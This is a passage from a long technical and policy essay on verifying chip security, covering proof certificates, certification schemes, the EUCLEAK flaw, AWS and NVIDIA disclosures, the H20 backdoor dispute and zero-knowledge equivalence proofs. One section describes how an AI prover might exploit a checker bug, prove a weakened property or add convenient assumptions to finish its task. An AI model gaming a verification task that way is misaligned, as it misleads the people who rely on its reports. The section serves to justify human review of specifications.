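Certificates have an obvious use for the many blocks that designers license from other companies. In proof-carrying hardware, the buyer states a property and the supplier delivers the block with a proof that the block has it. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a computer accepts a program from an untrusted source only if the program comes with a checkable proof that it is safe to run.

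Suppose a buyer wants a debug lock whose registers L and D are never both 1. The supplier sends the repaired design and the invariant, which here is the property itself. The buyer's software builds its own formula from the design it received, rather than using one from the supplier, and checks the proof against that formula. If someone has since replaced an inverter so that the port opens only when the chip is locked, the check fails, and no other certificate could make it succeed. The supplier does the slow search once, and each buyer runs only the quick check.

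This works well for FPGAs, because the user can check a configuration file just before loading it. For a manufactured chip, the check happens before fabrication, so it can't detect changes the foundry makes. It also protects only against violations of the stated property. A block with a valid proof about its debug port could still leak a key through timing. The buyer also has to see enough of the design to build the formula.

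A certificate fails if it doesn't fit the circuit, but a signed review could be attached to any design unless a cryptographic hash ties it to one version. The designer puts the RTL, specification, assumptions, scripts and results into an archive and computes its hash, and the reviewer signs the hash together with the conclusion. A buyer who receives the archive can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. With a 256-bit hash function such as SHA-256, a dishonest designer would need about 2^128 attempts to find two different archives with the same hash.

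The designer can also arrange the hashes as a tree. Each file is hashed, then neighboring hashes are combined and hashed again until only one is left, and this is the value that is signed. With 1,024 files, the designer can show a regulator the file of assumptions and ten other hashes. The regulator hashes the file and combines the result with each of the ten in order, hashing again each time. If the final hash matches the signed value, the file belonged to the reviewed archive, and the regulator doesn't have to open the other 1,023 files to confirm this.

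One aim of the Viper project, according to Brock and Hunt, was to avoid the common problem of processors that shared a part number but behaved differently because the manufacturer had revised the design. Yet the people proving Viper correct and the people manufacturing it apparently worked from different documents. They could have compared hashes to check immediately whether they had the same files.

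However, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash even though the circuit is the same. The designer then needs to check that the two versions are equivalent or rerun the proof. A hash also can't link the archive to a physical chip. A GPU can report the hash of its firmware because it can read its firmware, but it can't read its own transistors to produce a similar hash of its circuit.

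### What AI changes

Proofs have been expensive mainly because of the labor they require, such as the twenty person-years spent on part of Intel's Core i7. AI is quickly reducing that labor, most visibly in software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, and a person reading one line a second would need about 25 working years to read all 180 million lines.

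Results on hardware are newer and so far smaller. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that Harmonic opened its AI system, Aristotle, to customers for hardware checks in October 2026. Aristotle reads a design and suggests properties, then lists which ones it proved, which it couldn't prove, and the assumptions behind each result. Researchers affiliated with General Atomics ran it on Verilog already used in a diagnostic instrument at a fusion laboratory in San Diego, and it found several rare errors that might have taken people days to find.

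In a second exercise, Aristotle started from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. It wrote a C program for a calculation in the paper, wrote a hardware version for an FPGA, and proved that the two give bit-for-bit identical results. This took four hours. The proof rules out a mistake in converting the C program to hardware, but it doesn't show that either version matches the paper. If Aristotle misread a formula in the same way for both versions, they would still be equivalent.

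Research funders are now paying for larger attempts. In 2026, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, written largely by AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers on the same GPUs. If that software fails to keep customers isolated, one customer's queries could be exposed to another. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, with funding from a RAND program, that tests the approach on about 1,200 lines of encryption code in the Linux kernel. If the attempt fails, the team plans to document where the tools or the AI fell short.

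*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and suggests that AI could make it affordable for many more components. None of these projects comes close to covering a complete AI accelerator. An AI prover would also need the RTL, which only the designer and a few partners have for a commercial accelerator. Cheaper proofs could therefore give designers more evidence to show without giving outsiders any more access to the RTL.

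### Why people still have to read the specification

ARIA's call rests on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is right for the proof itself, because a checking program rejects a wrong step whether a professor, a solver or a dishonest AI wrote it. But if the checking program has a soundness bug, an AI that searches hard enough for a proof the program will accept might find the bug instead of a valid proof. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* therefore recommends paying bounties for such bugs and verifying the verification tools themselves.

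No program can reject a valid proof of the wrong statement. Consider the original, faulty debug lock, whose port could stay open for one cycle after the chip locked. An AI instructed to prove it secure would fail on "L and D are never both 1". But it could prove this instead:

if L was 1 one tick ago, D is 0 now.

This weaker statement follows directly from the faulty rule, D' = (D or req) and not L. The certificate would be valid, and in a report the statement might sound like what the engineer wanted. To notice the problem, someone has to see that the statement doesn't cover the first cycle after locking. An AI could also prove the original property by adding an assumption that firmware locks the chip only when the port is closed and no debug request is arriving. The AI needn't intend to deceive anyone, since weakening the statement is an easy way to finish the task.

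Human reviewers should therefore check the properties, the assumptions and the definitions these rely on, and leave the proof to the checking program. This is much less to read, but it isn't easy. Hasan and colleagues note that AI-generated properties are useful only if they compile, run correctly and meaningfully constrain the design. Mutation analysis can automatically test whether properties constrain the design, but it won't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot, such as the resets missing from Viper's specification.

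*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes working out what existing systems are supposed to do as an enormous problem, because much of the knowledge is in old emails, bug reports and people's heads. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied that he expects this problem to matter less in the long run. If a proof covers a whole system, the specifications of its internal parts become steps in the proof, and a mistake in one of them makes the larger proof fail. People then have to review only the specification of the whole system.

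The Ibex proof partly supports Chlipala. Its hundreds of internal properties don't need individual review, because together they imply a claim about the requests on the core's outer pins. But the reader still has to trust the description of the RISC-V instruction set, which is long and was edited by the team in a few places. NVIDIA hasn't published an exact specification of its tensor cores, so outsiders have no outermost statement to review. A rule such as "the processor never starts with unsigned firmware" is short enough for a regulator to read in full, if the definition of "signed" is in the same file.

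## Who can inspect the evidence today

Everyone except the chip's designer depends on what the designer shows them, what the law lets them demand, and what they can measure on a chip they have. A regulator, for example, can't read even a short rule about firmware unless someone gives them the file that contains it.

The table shows who can usually inspect the evidence for a closed commercial chip with security functions. "Proof" here means the properties, assumptions and proof files, not a statement that a proof exists.

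| Party | Specification | Design | Proof | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | All | All, except inside some licensed blocks | All | All |
| Corporate buyer | Manuals, and more under a confidentiality agreement | Rarely | Rarely | Summaries, plus its own tests |
| Cloud customer | Public documents | No | No | Attestation reports for the rented machine |
| Accredited laboratory | The documents for the functions under evaluation | The parts under evaluation, at higher levels | A formal model, if the level requires one | The designer's records and its own tests |
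| Certification body | The same documents | Can ask, but mostly relies on the laboratory | Can ask, but mostly relies on the laboratory | The laboratory's report |
| Market regulator | On demand | On demand, if needed to judge conformity | On demand, if a proof exists | On demand |
| Independent researcher | Public documents and patents | Only if the design is open | Only if the designer published it | Their own measurements |

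A buyer's access depends largely on bargaining power, since a company ordering tens of thousands of GPUs can negotiate for documents that a hospital ordering ten cannot. Cloud customers have even less access because they don't hold the chip and so can't send it to a laboratory. Regulators have strong formal rights, but they need staff who know what evidence to request and can understand it.

### Certification under the Common Criteria

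The Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating chip security. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document stating what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. It then pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against that document. A certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

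The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each adds to what the designer must hand over:

| Level | Main additions | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 to 3 | Design documents and test records | None |
| EAL 4 | Source code or RTL of the security functions | None |
| EAL 5 | Design description in a semiformal notation, with fixed syntax and defined meaning | None |
| EAL 6 | A complete mapping from the design description to the source code or RTL | A formal model of the security policy never reaches an insecure state |
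| EAL 7 | A formal specification of the interfaces and a formal high-level design | Also that the high-level design agrees with that specification |

An EAL 6 model might include the policy that ordinary programs never write to protected memory. The designer proves that the model satisfies this policy, but no level requires a proof about the RTL. The laboratory inspects the connection between the model and the RTL, much as Viper's designers read through the results left by Cohn's second proof. The Ibex proof goes further than EAL 7 in covering the RTL, but the laboratory also attacks real chips, which Ploix's team did not do.

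The European Union has had its own version, the EUCC, since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria's requirements under a 2024 regulation and has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how strong an attacker the laboratory imitates. In 2026 BSI issued "high" certificates for two Infineon chips, one at EAL 6 (BSI, 2026) and the other at EAL 5 with some additions (BSI, 2026). A buyer who knows only that a chip is "EUCC High" therefore can't tell whether anyone wrote a formal model of it.

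Both certificates carry a note that the worldwide recognition arrangement covers components only up to EAL 2. Laboratories first see source code at EAL 4 and formal models at EAL 6, so the arrangement does not oblige a foreign government to accept the parts of the evaluation that matter most here.

The public can read the certificate, a certification report and a security target, which the manufacturer has usually shortened for publication. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), on the EAL 5 chip, is 32 pages long. The RTL, any formal model and the laboratory's detailed findings remain confidential. Certificates expire, normally within five years under the EUCC. One that BSI (2025) issued to Infineon for another EAL 6 chip is valid until September 2030.

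Manufacturers also help write the requirements. Security targets for this kind of chip usually follow a protection profile, a published template for a whole class of products. The industry association Eurosmart issued new profiles in March 2026. Its *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) lists Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales as sponsors of the work. These companies know the attacks well, but they also have to sell chips that meet the requirements. Anyone can read the profiles and look for missing threats, but the public can't inspect the models and proofs in the same way.

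### FIPS 140-3, S.A.F.E. and the Cyber Resilience Act

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign it and store keys. An accredited laboratory sees the source code or RTL and tests the module, and the two governments review its findings. They then publish a certificate and a security policy written by the vendor. All four levels require a finite state model, similar to the state machines used in model checking, but the standard doesn't require any proofs about it. At the highest level, designers must also annotate their code with conditions that should hold before and after each component runs, but they don't have to provide a machine-checked proof. NIST, the American standards agency, set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving the remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to a historical list.

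The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, runs a program called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which focuses on firmware. A device maker pays an approved security company to read its source code. The maker receives the full findings, and the public gets a short signed report with a hash of the reviewed firmware and a list of unfixed flaws. Customers can compare that hash with the one their device reports to check that the review covers the code they are running. They still have to trust the reviewer about what the code does, and the program doesn't require formal proofs.

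The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost every product with digital elements sold in the Union. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and the remaining duties begin on December 11, 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but tamper-resistant processors need an outside assessment. A national authority can make a reasoned request for internal documents about design, development or production if it needs them to judge whether a product complies, and the manufacturer must provide them. This lets regulators examine closed designs in a way no buyer can. But the Act doesn't require formal verification of chips, so there may be no proof for an authority to inspect.

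### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche described a way to recover secret signing keys from devices containing certain Infineon chips, including YubiKeys, which people use to log in. heise online's *EUCLEAK* explains that one step of the signature calculation in Infineon's software library varied in how long it took, and an attacker could work out the key from that variation. The attack requires the device itself, expensive equipment and considerable skill.

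These were well-known products that had been extensively tested. Roche's *EUCLEAK* quotes Infineon as saying that the chip family he examined allows certification up to EAL 6+. His company, NinjaLab, counted about 80 top-level evaluations over 14 years in which no one noticed the flaw.

If each of 80 independent evaluations had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. With a 1% chance each, it is 45%. So either every evaluation was very unlikely to find this leak or, as seems more plausible, they weren't independent. The products shared a library, and laboratories build on earlier results for components that have already passed, so the 80 certificates may have represented only a few new examinations of the faulty step.

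Formal models at EAL 6 would not necessarily have helped, because a model of who may access which memory does not cover how long a calculation takes. The right property to prove was the two-run comparison described earlier, in which different secrets must produce the same timing. No evaluation level requires a proof of this property. The danger was already known, since Roche's laboratory had published a similar attack in 2021 on signatures made by older NXP security chips, which had also been certified.

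BSI told heise online that it had recertified three Infineon products with corrected software and was still analyzing others with manufacturers and laboratories. It had already announced that the German identity card was not vulnerable. Asked how customers would find out, BSI said that manufacturers inform their own customers, and that certified chips are parts of complex supply chains that generally don't deal with end consumers. Some products could receive an update, while others might require risk management instead. Infineon corrected its library. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, rated the flaw moderate and had already moved its newer keys to a different library, but it could not update the keys it had sold.

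Closed evaluation may still be useful. Outsiders don't know how many flaws the laboratories caught before the chips went on sale, and open-source cryptographic libraries have also had timing leaks for years. But people who relied on the certificates couldn't see that the evaluations had missed a timing leak in one calculation, which an outsider found.

### Open roots of trust

OpenTitan and Caliptra are root-of-trust designs that anyone can download. lowRISC coordinates OpenTitan and publishes its RTL, firmware, documentation, test plans and test results. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as a block to build into larger data-center chips, and its RTL and firmware are public too. An outsider can therefore do work that only a laboratory could do on a closed chip. For example, the Kaiserslautern group used UPEC to redesign OpenTitan's access controls.

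Only parts of OpenTitan and Caliptra have formal proofs. OpenTitan's engineers used the commercial tool Jasper to prove properties of selected blocks, such as the one that handles security alarms, and to check the wiring between blocks. They tested most of the rest by simulation. Caliptra's files include formal properties that the verification company LUBIS EDA wrote for some of the cryptographic units, also for commercial tools. Nobody appears to have published a proof for Caliptra's processor comparable to the one for Ibex, the processor OpenTitan uses.

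An outsider can read these properties for free but needs an expensive license to repeat many of the proofs with the original tools. Moving the properties to free tools takes work because those tools accept only part of the language engineers use to write them. lowRISC has done that work for the Ibex core, but the version it verified has no cache, whereas the version in OpenTitan has an instruction cache and runs two copies of the core side by side. OpenTitan also includes scripts for checking the masking of its encryption unit with Alma, a free program.

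Parts of a chip can stay closed even when its RTL is published. The memory blocks, analog sensors and layout of an OpenTitan chip come partly from suppliers who keep their designs secret. A company that builds Caliptra into a GPU also decides how to connect it to the rest of the GPU, and the design of those connections is closed. Inspectors would still have to rule out the decoy described earlier, a genuine and verified block that doesn't control anything.

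An open GPU with a proof is possible on a small scale. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) presents Mangrove, a research design with a machine-checked proof that the hardware follows its instruction set. Lee wrote the design and the proof in Rocq, which is free, so repeating the proof requires no license fees. No company sells an AI accelerator with anything similar.

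### What Amazon shows its customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone further than most cloud companies in describing what it proved. On servers with its Graviton5 processor, a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine controls all access to customers' memory, including access by the rest of the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced in June 2026 that the program was in use on all Graviton5 servers and called the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

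In December 2025, Mulligan (2025) wrote in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof was about 260,000 lines for the theorem prover Isabelle and that the program behaves as specified "for all operations". By 2026 the proof had grown to 330,000 lines, and the team described its scope more precisely. Chong, Dockins and colleagues explain that it covers the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of memory faults, while the management of PCI devices remains future work. This gap is important for AI because GPUs and other accelerators usually connect to a server through PCI, and a customer who had read only the first announcement could easily have missed it.

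The confidentiality theorem also allows some information to leave a virtual machine, just as a chip must be allowed to output its signatures. A customer needs the list of permitted flows to know what the theorem guarantees. AWS assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, so the proof doesn't cover the Graviton5 chip itself.

Amazon promised in December 2025 to work with customers to give them access to the implementation so they could evaluate it and the proofs. Six months later, with the product on general sale, Saidi still described only a plan, now to make the source code and proofs available to third parties for independent inspection. Outsiders can already study the method, because AWS has released AutoCorrode, the library the proofs depend on, and the team ran a public tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, at the programming-languages conference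 PLDI in 2026. The library and tutorial would help someone check the proofs of this program if they had access to those proofs.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the support for AWS's claims: white papers from 2022 and 2026, binding service terms, and a review by the security company NCC Group. The white papers and terms are AWS's own statements, though the terms would give a customer grounds to sue. The NCC review is independent, but it dates from 2023 and covered the older system's architecture, so it cannot support a proof finished three years later.

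Even with the source code and proofs, a customer would have to know that the server they rent runs the verified version of the program. AWS lets customers attest the software in their own virtual machines. They would need a similar attestation for the layer beneath those machines, and a reason to trust whoever signs it.

### What NVIDIA has disclosed

NVIDIA uses formal methods too, at least for firmware. Black Hat's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), the summary of a talk by NVIDIA engineers, reports that each of the company's chipsets contains 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors and that the number shipped passed a billion in 2024. According to Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), NVIDIA wrote the unchangeable first boot code and the kernel that separates programs on these processors in SPARK, a restricted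 form of Ada designed so that a tool can prove properties of the code.

*NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, published by AdaCore, which sells the tools, reports that NVIDIA proves its most critical components have no runtime errors and, for its root-of-trust programs, also proves that they conform to specifications. If boot code copies n bytes of firmware into a 4,096-byte buffer, for example, the tool excludes a runtime error by proving that n is at most 4,096 wherever the copy happens. Boot code that accepted forged signatures could still pass this check. Excluding that fault requires a proof that the code conforms to a specification that covers signatures.

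AdaCore also writes that NVIDIA can demonstrate the absence of runtime errors to customers and regulators. Anyone with the source code could run the free version of the SPARK prover, but NVIDIA keeps the code closed. The proofs cover what Bristol, also of AdaCore, calls selected components, and they assume that the processors execute instructions correctly. To support that assumption, NVIDIA would need a proof about the processors' RTL, like the one for Ibex, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

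Public documents outline how an NVIDIA GPU starts but leave out some of the most important steps. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the driver sends the GPU's security processor the location of a firmware image, along with a hash, a signature and the public key for checking it. The signature check protects against malicious firmware only if the chip also confirms that the key belongs to NVIDIA. Otherwise, an attacker could sign malicious firmware and send it with their own public key. The confirmation has to happen inside the GPU, in code that outsiders can't read.

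Gu and colleagues met the same obstacle when they reconstructed the confidential mode of the H100. They changed NVIDIA's open driver to record which parts of the GPU it contacted and when, and substituted modified libraries where the software was closed. They learned a lot about the messages between processor and GPU this way, but could often only infer what happened after a message arrived. For example, an NVIDIA talk described the Foundation Security Processor as the part that switches on confidential mode and performs attestation, whereas the company's patents assign both jobs to another part, called SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean toward SEC2 and note that the difference doesn't matter for security, since both parts lie inside the trusted boundary. But an engineer proving a property has to know which circuit and which firmware it is about, and here even specialists could not be certain from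 outside.

### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025) in its H20 chip and to submit supporting material. NVIDIA had designed the H20, a GPU, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave two reasons, neither of which is evidence that the H20 contained hidden functions: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

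NVIDIA answered with a flat denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a secret way to disable chips would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. NVIDIA had a commercial reason not to plant a backdoor, since it would lose customers everywhere if one were discovered. But the post is a company statement, in the terms of the earlier comparison of evidence, and offers no design evidence. It refers to internal testing, "independent validation" and compliance with standards without naming a validator or a report.

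It doesn't seem to have changed Beijing's mind. By August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) had reported that officials were discouraging Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government and security work. In December President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. China approved a first batch in January 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that more than eight months passed before any arrived, partly because Beijing held back permission. In November NVIDIA was still selling only small amounts there. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so it's unclear from these decisions how seriously it took the danger of a backdoor.

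The new H200 sales give Chinese buyers another reason for suspicion. Companies in Taiwan assemble the chips, but the United States requires them to pass through its territory on the way to China so that it can collect a 25% tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). There is no sign that anyone tampers with them there, but a cautious buyer would want to rule it out, and inspecting only a sample would probably miss changes to a few chosen chips.

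NVIDIA has since become more open about part of an optional monitoring service it offers data centers. When it announced the service, NVIDIA repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest reports that the program that collects the data is now open source, so operators can see exactly what it sends. But a hidden function in the firmware or silicon would not need that program to work. The service also checks the integrity of GPUs through NVIDIA's own attestation servers, which gives little assurance to someone who suspects NVIDIA.

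China could have proved its accusation with a single example, such as a message that shuts down an H20 in front of witnesses or a photograph of a circuit with no innocent purpose. To disprove the accusation, NVIDIA had to show that no message could shut down the chip and that no such circuit existed anywhere in it.

A laboratory could test some of the fear without NVIDIA's help by running H20s on an isolated network and recording all outgoing data. This would show whether the chips regularly reported their location. A dormant function would be much harder to detect. For example, if a particular 128-bit number in the data stopped the chip, a laboratory trying random numbers would almost certainly never find it.

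To rule out such a trigger, a checker needs the design. Suppose the signal "stop" halts the GPU's computing cores, "owner" indicates that the owner's software has requested a halt, and "fault" comes from protective circuits, such as those that guard against overheating. The property to prove is that stop is 1 only when owner or fault is 1. With the RTL, a model checker could try to prove this for every possible input, but the proof would have to cover every block that can affect these three signals. Checking for location data leaving the chip would require a similar property.

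The firmware can also stop the GPU by giving the cores no work. The checker would therefore need the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that it produces the exact file on the chip, and would have to repeat the work for each update that NVIDIA signs. Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware is harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a processor built for auditing. The checker would also have to confirm that the silicon matches the RTL. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the design's source code among the unsolved research problems.

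A certificate would not have replaced all this. An evaluation covers only the functions named in its security target, and the regulator in Beijing would have had to trust a laboratory in Essen or a review firm in the United States. The most direct solution was to give the regulator the RTL and the firmware source. But NVIDIA would then have handed its most valuable secrets to the government of a country whose companies are trying to build competing chips, and American export controls would probably have forbidden it.

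## Proving a design correct without revealing it

Companies that license circuit blocks to each other face a milder form of NVIDIA's problem with the Chinese regulator. The buyer wants proof that a block works before paying, but the seller doesn't want to show the block until it has been paid. The seller can give the buyer temporary access before the sale, but *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson et al., 2026) warns that this exposes the seller to theft. The seller can also use an industry standard, IEEE 1735, to encrypt the file so that only approved design tools can read it. Both sides then have to trust the tool vendors, and researchers have found weaknesses in how commercial tools apply the standard.

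A zero-knowledge proof could make early access unnecessary. This protocol convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else except agreed leakage, such as the length of the proof.

### Fixing the design in advance

The seller first has to commit to the design the proof is about, because otherwise they could prove one circuit correct and deliver another. A commitment is a value that fixes a secret file without revealing it. It has to be hiding, so that the buyer learns nothing about the file, and binding, so that the seller can't later present a different one. An ordinary hash is binding but doesn't always hide the file, because anyone who can guess the file can hash the guess and compare.

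ZK-CEC, the protocol that Shen and colleagues developed for circuits, turns the design into a long list of numbers and commits to each one. For a secret number u, a preparatory procedure gives the seller a number q and gives the buyer two random numbers, v and Δ, such that

q = v + uΔ.

Neither side sees the other's numbers. The buyer keeps the same Δ throughout and gets a new v for every commitment. To open a commitment, the seller reveals u and q, and the buyer checks the equation.

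Suppose u = 5, v = 20 and Δ = 7, so q = 55. To claim later that u was 6, the seller would have to present 62 instead of 55. The difference is Δ, which the seller doesn't know. In the real protocol Δ is one of 2^128 possible values, so the seller has almost no chance of guessing it. The buyer learns nothing about u before the opening, because v and Δ are random and independent of u.

If the seller has committed to two numbers, adding the two equations gives a commitment to their sum, with the same Δ. The buyer can therefore check that secret numbers satisfy an equation without seeing the numbers. Products require extra messages between the two sides.

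### Checking a refutation without reading it

The proof that two circuits are equivalent is a refutation, a chain of resolution steps that ends in the empty clause. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo et al., 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a protocol that translates clauses into polynomials and lets someone check such a chain without seeing it.

Give each wire a number, and let 20 minus that number stand for its negation. If a is 2, c is 3 and d is 5, then "not c" is 17. A clause becomes a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of its terms, so "a or not c" becomes (t − 2)(t − 17). One step in the earlier example derived "a or d" from "a or not c" and "c or d". That step is valid because of two identities:

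(t − 2)(t − 17) · (t − 5) = (t − 2)(t − 5) · (t − 17)

(t − 3)(t − 5) · (t − 2) = (t − 2)(t − 5) · (t − 3)

Each line adds to an old clause the term it lacks, which gives the new clause together with "not c" in one line and "c" in the other, as resolution requires. The seller commits to the coefficients of all these polynomials. The buyer then picks a random value of t, and the two sides confirm, using only commitments, that both identities hold at that value and that 3 and 17 add to 20. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at most at three values of t, so with 2^128 values to choose from, a false step has almost no chance of passing.

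The seller also keeps all the clauses in a committed table and retrieves them by secret position, so the buyer can't tell which clauses a step combines. At the end, the seller shows that the last clause is empty. The buyer learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause.

To test whether a protocol leaks anything beyond the fact being proved, cryptographers try to write a program that has no access to the secret but produces a conversation the buyer couldn't distinguish from a real one. If such a program exists, the buyer could have generated the conversation alone, so they can't have learned anything more from the real one.

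ZKUNSAT hides the refutation, but the formula is public. Hiding the refutation is useful if it is itself valuable. For example, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* that a refutation may reveal how a proprietary solver makes its choices. Shen and colleagues see less value in this, because anyone who has the formula can run their own solver on it, and in practice that is usually no slower than checking a secret refutation.

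Memory has been the main obstacle to using ZKUNSAT on larger formulas. Solvers produce chains of resolution steps, and ZKUNSAT commits to every intermediate clause in each chain. On 510 formulas from a 2002 solver competition, with a limit of 32 gigabytes, it succeeded on 220 and ran out of memory on the rest. Karthikeyan and colleagues commit only to the clause at the end of each chain. The chain lengths would reveal something about the refutation, so they split long chains and pad short ones until every chain has 16 steps. Their method succeeded on 357 of the formulas. The seller has to choose the fixed length without looking at the refutation, and must not repeat the proof with other lengths, because comparing the totals could reveal how long the original chains were.

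### When the formula is secret too

A seller who wants to hide a circuit has to hide the formula that describes it, and then a valid refutation may mean nothing. Suppose the secret formula contains these two clauses:

- x
- not x

Two contradictory clauses give the empty clause in one resolution step. A seller could add them to the description of any circuit and "prove" that it multiplies, encrypts or never leaks a key.

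ZK-CEC prevents this with four checks. In the earlier example, the specification was an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c. The other circuit, now the seller's secret, had output d. The public clauses describe the AND gate and state that c and d differ.

- **The public part is genuine.** The buyer writes out the public clauses independently, and the seller opens the commitments to them so that the buyer can compare.
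- **The refutation is valid.** The seller proves this with ZKUNSAT's method, applied to the public and secret clauses together.
- **The secret part is satisfiable.** The seller shows that some assignment, such as a = b = d = 1, makes every secret clause true. Codes made with a secret key hide the values of internal wires. No assignment satisfies both "x" and "not x", so this check excludes the forgery above.
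- **The secret part shares only interface variables with the public part.** Here those are a, b and d. Without this rule, the seller could submit the clauses "c or not d" and "not c or d", which just say that d equals c. They are satisfiable and would pass the other checks, but they copy the answer from the specification instead of describing a circuit.

The four checks still appear to leave a gap. A secret formula consisting of "not a" and "not d" is satisfiable and uses only interface variables. It also contradicts the public clauses, because c must be 0 when a is 0, and d is 0 as well, so the outputs can't differ. All four checks succeed, yet no circuit has this formula, since it forbids the input a = 1. Shen and colleagues argue that their checks force any contradiction to arise at the interface. The contradiction does arise there in this example, but the formula still doesn't describe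 a circuit.

To close the gap, the seller would also have to prove that the secret formula allows every input. The seller could do this directly by committing to a list of gates and proving that the clauses come from that list. Alternatively, the seller could prove the statement "for every input there is an output", which needs more than a satisfiability proof. In *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built zero-knowledge proofs for statements of this kind and used them to show that a partly specified circuit can be completed to match a customer's target. They verified their circuit examples within 300 seconds, but their formulas are public.

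The gap matters less if whoever checks the proof later sees the design. In a sale, the seller eventually opens the commitments in exchange for payment, and a buyer who looks at the clauses would see that they don't describe a circuit. A regulator who never receives the design couldn't make this check.

### What ZK-CEC costs

Shen and colleagues tested ZK-CEC on 37 small circuits, with up to 80 gigabytes of memory for each side. A 10-bit adder took 6 seconds. A multiplier for 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format used in AI chips, took 27 seconds. This looks better than the results for integers below because such numbers usually have only three or four significant binary digits, so the multiplication inside is small.

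| Integer multiplier | Resolution steps | Size of largest clause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 16,250 | 50 | 53 seconds |
| 5-bit | 100,619 | 72 | 424 seconds |
| 6-bit | 667,234 | 106 | 4,125 seconds |

Each extra bit makes the refutation more than six times as long. The time grows even faster, by a factor of eight to ten, because the protocol hides clause sizes by padding every clause to the size of the largest. If each further bit multiplied the time by ten, the 11-bit multiplier needed for fp16 significands would take about 13 years, but memory would run out long before that.

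The seller can shorten the proof by merging resolution steps and storing only the clauses that the solver reuses. The proof for the AES S-box, a circuit that replaces one byte with another during encryption, took 4,951 seconds without this optimization and 1,763 seconds with it. On the multipliers that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, the optimized method still took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver. For the 5-bit multiplier, it took 160 seconds and the ordinary solver took 0.06.

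Without the optimization, the buyer learns the length of the refutation, the size of the largest clause, and the number of clauses and terms, which together indicate how many gates the circuit has. A seller may be glad to reveal the gate count, because a small circuit is a selling point. Everyone knows what an AES S-box computes, for example, but finding a smaller circuit for it is hard, and researchers keep improving the known ones. A seller with a smaller circuit can therefore advertise its size while keeping the arrangement of its gates secret.

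The optimization also reveals how many steps each merged group contains. Shen and colleagues defend this by counting the ways the groups could fit together. For a 4-bit adder with 90 groups, there are more than 89!, or about 10^136. That is too many to try, but the count doesn't rule out a buyer narrowing them down, for instance by comparing the group sizes with those of known designs. Karthikeyan and colleagues regard the same kind of leak as a violation of zero knowledge and avoid it with fixed-length chains.

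### Circuits with memory

ZK-CEC compares circuits that have no registers, but a company could use it on a larger design by checking the logic between registers piece by piece. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) deals with state machines directly. The seller commits to the initial states and the transition relation. The specification, the list of all conceivable states, and a certificate called a ranking function are public.

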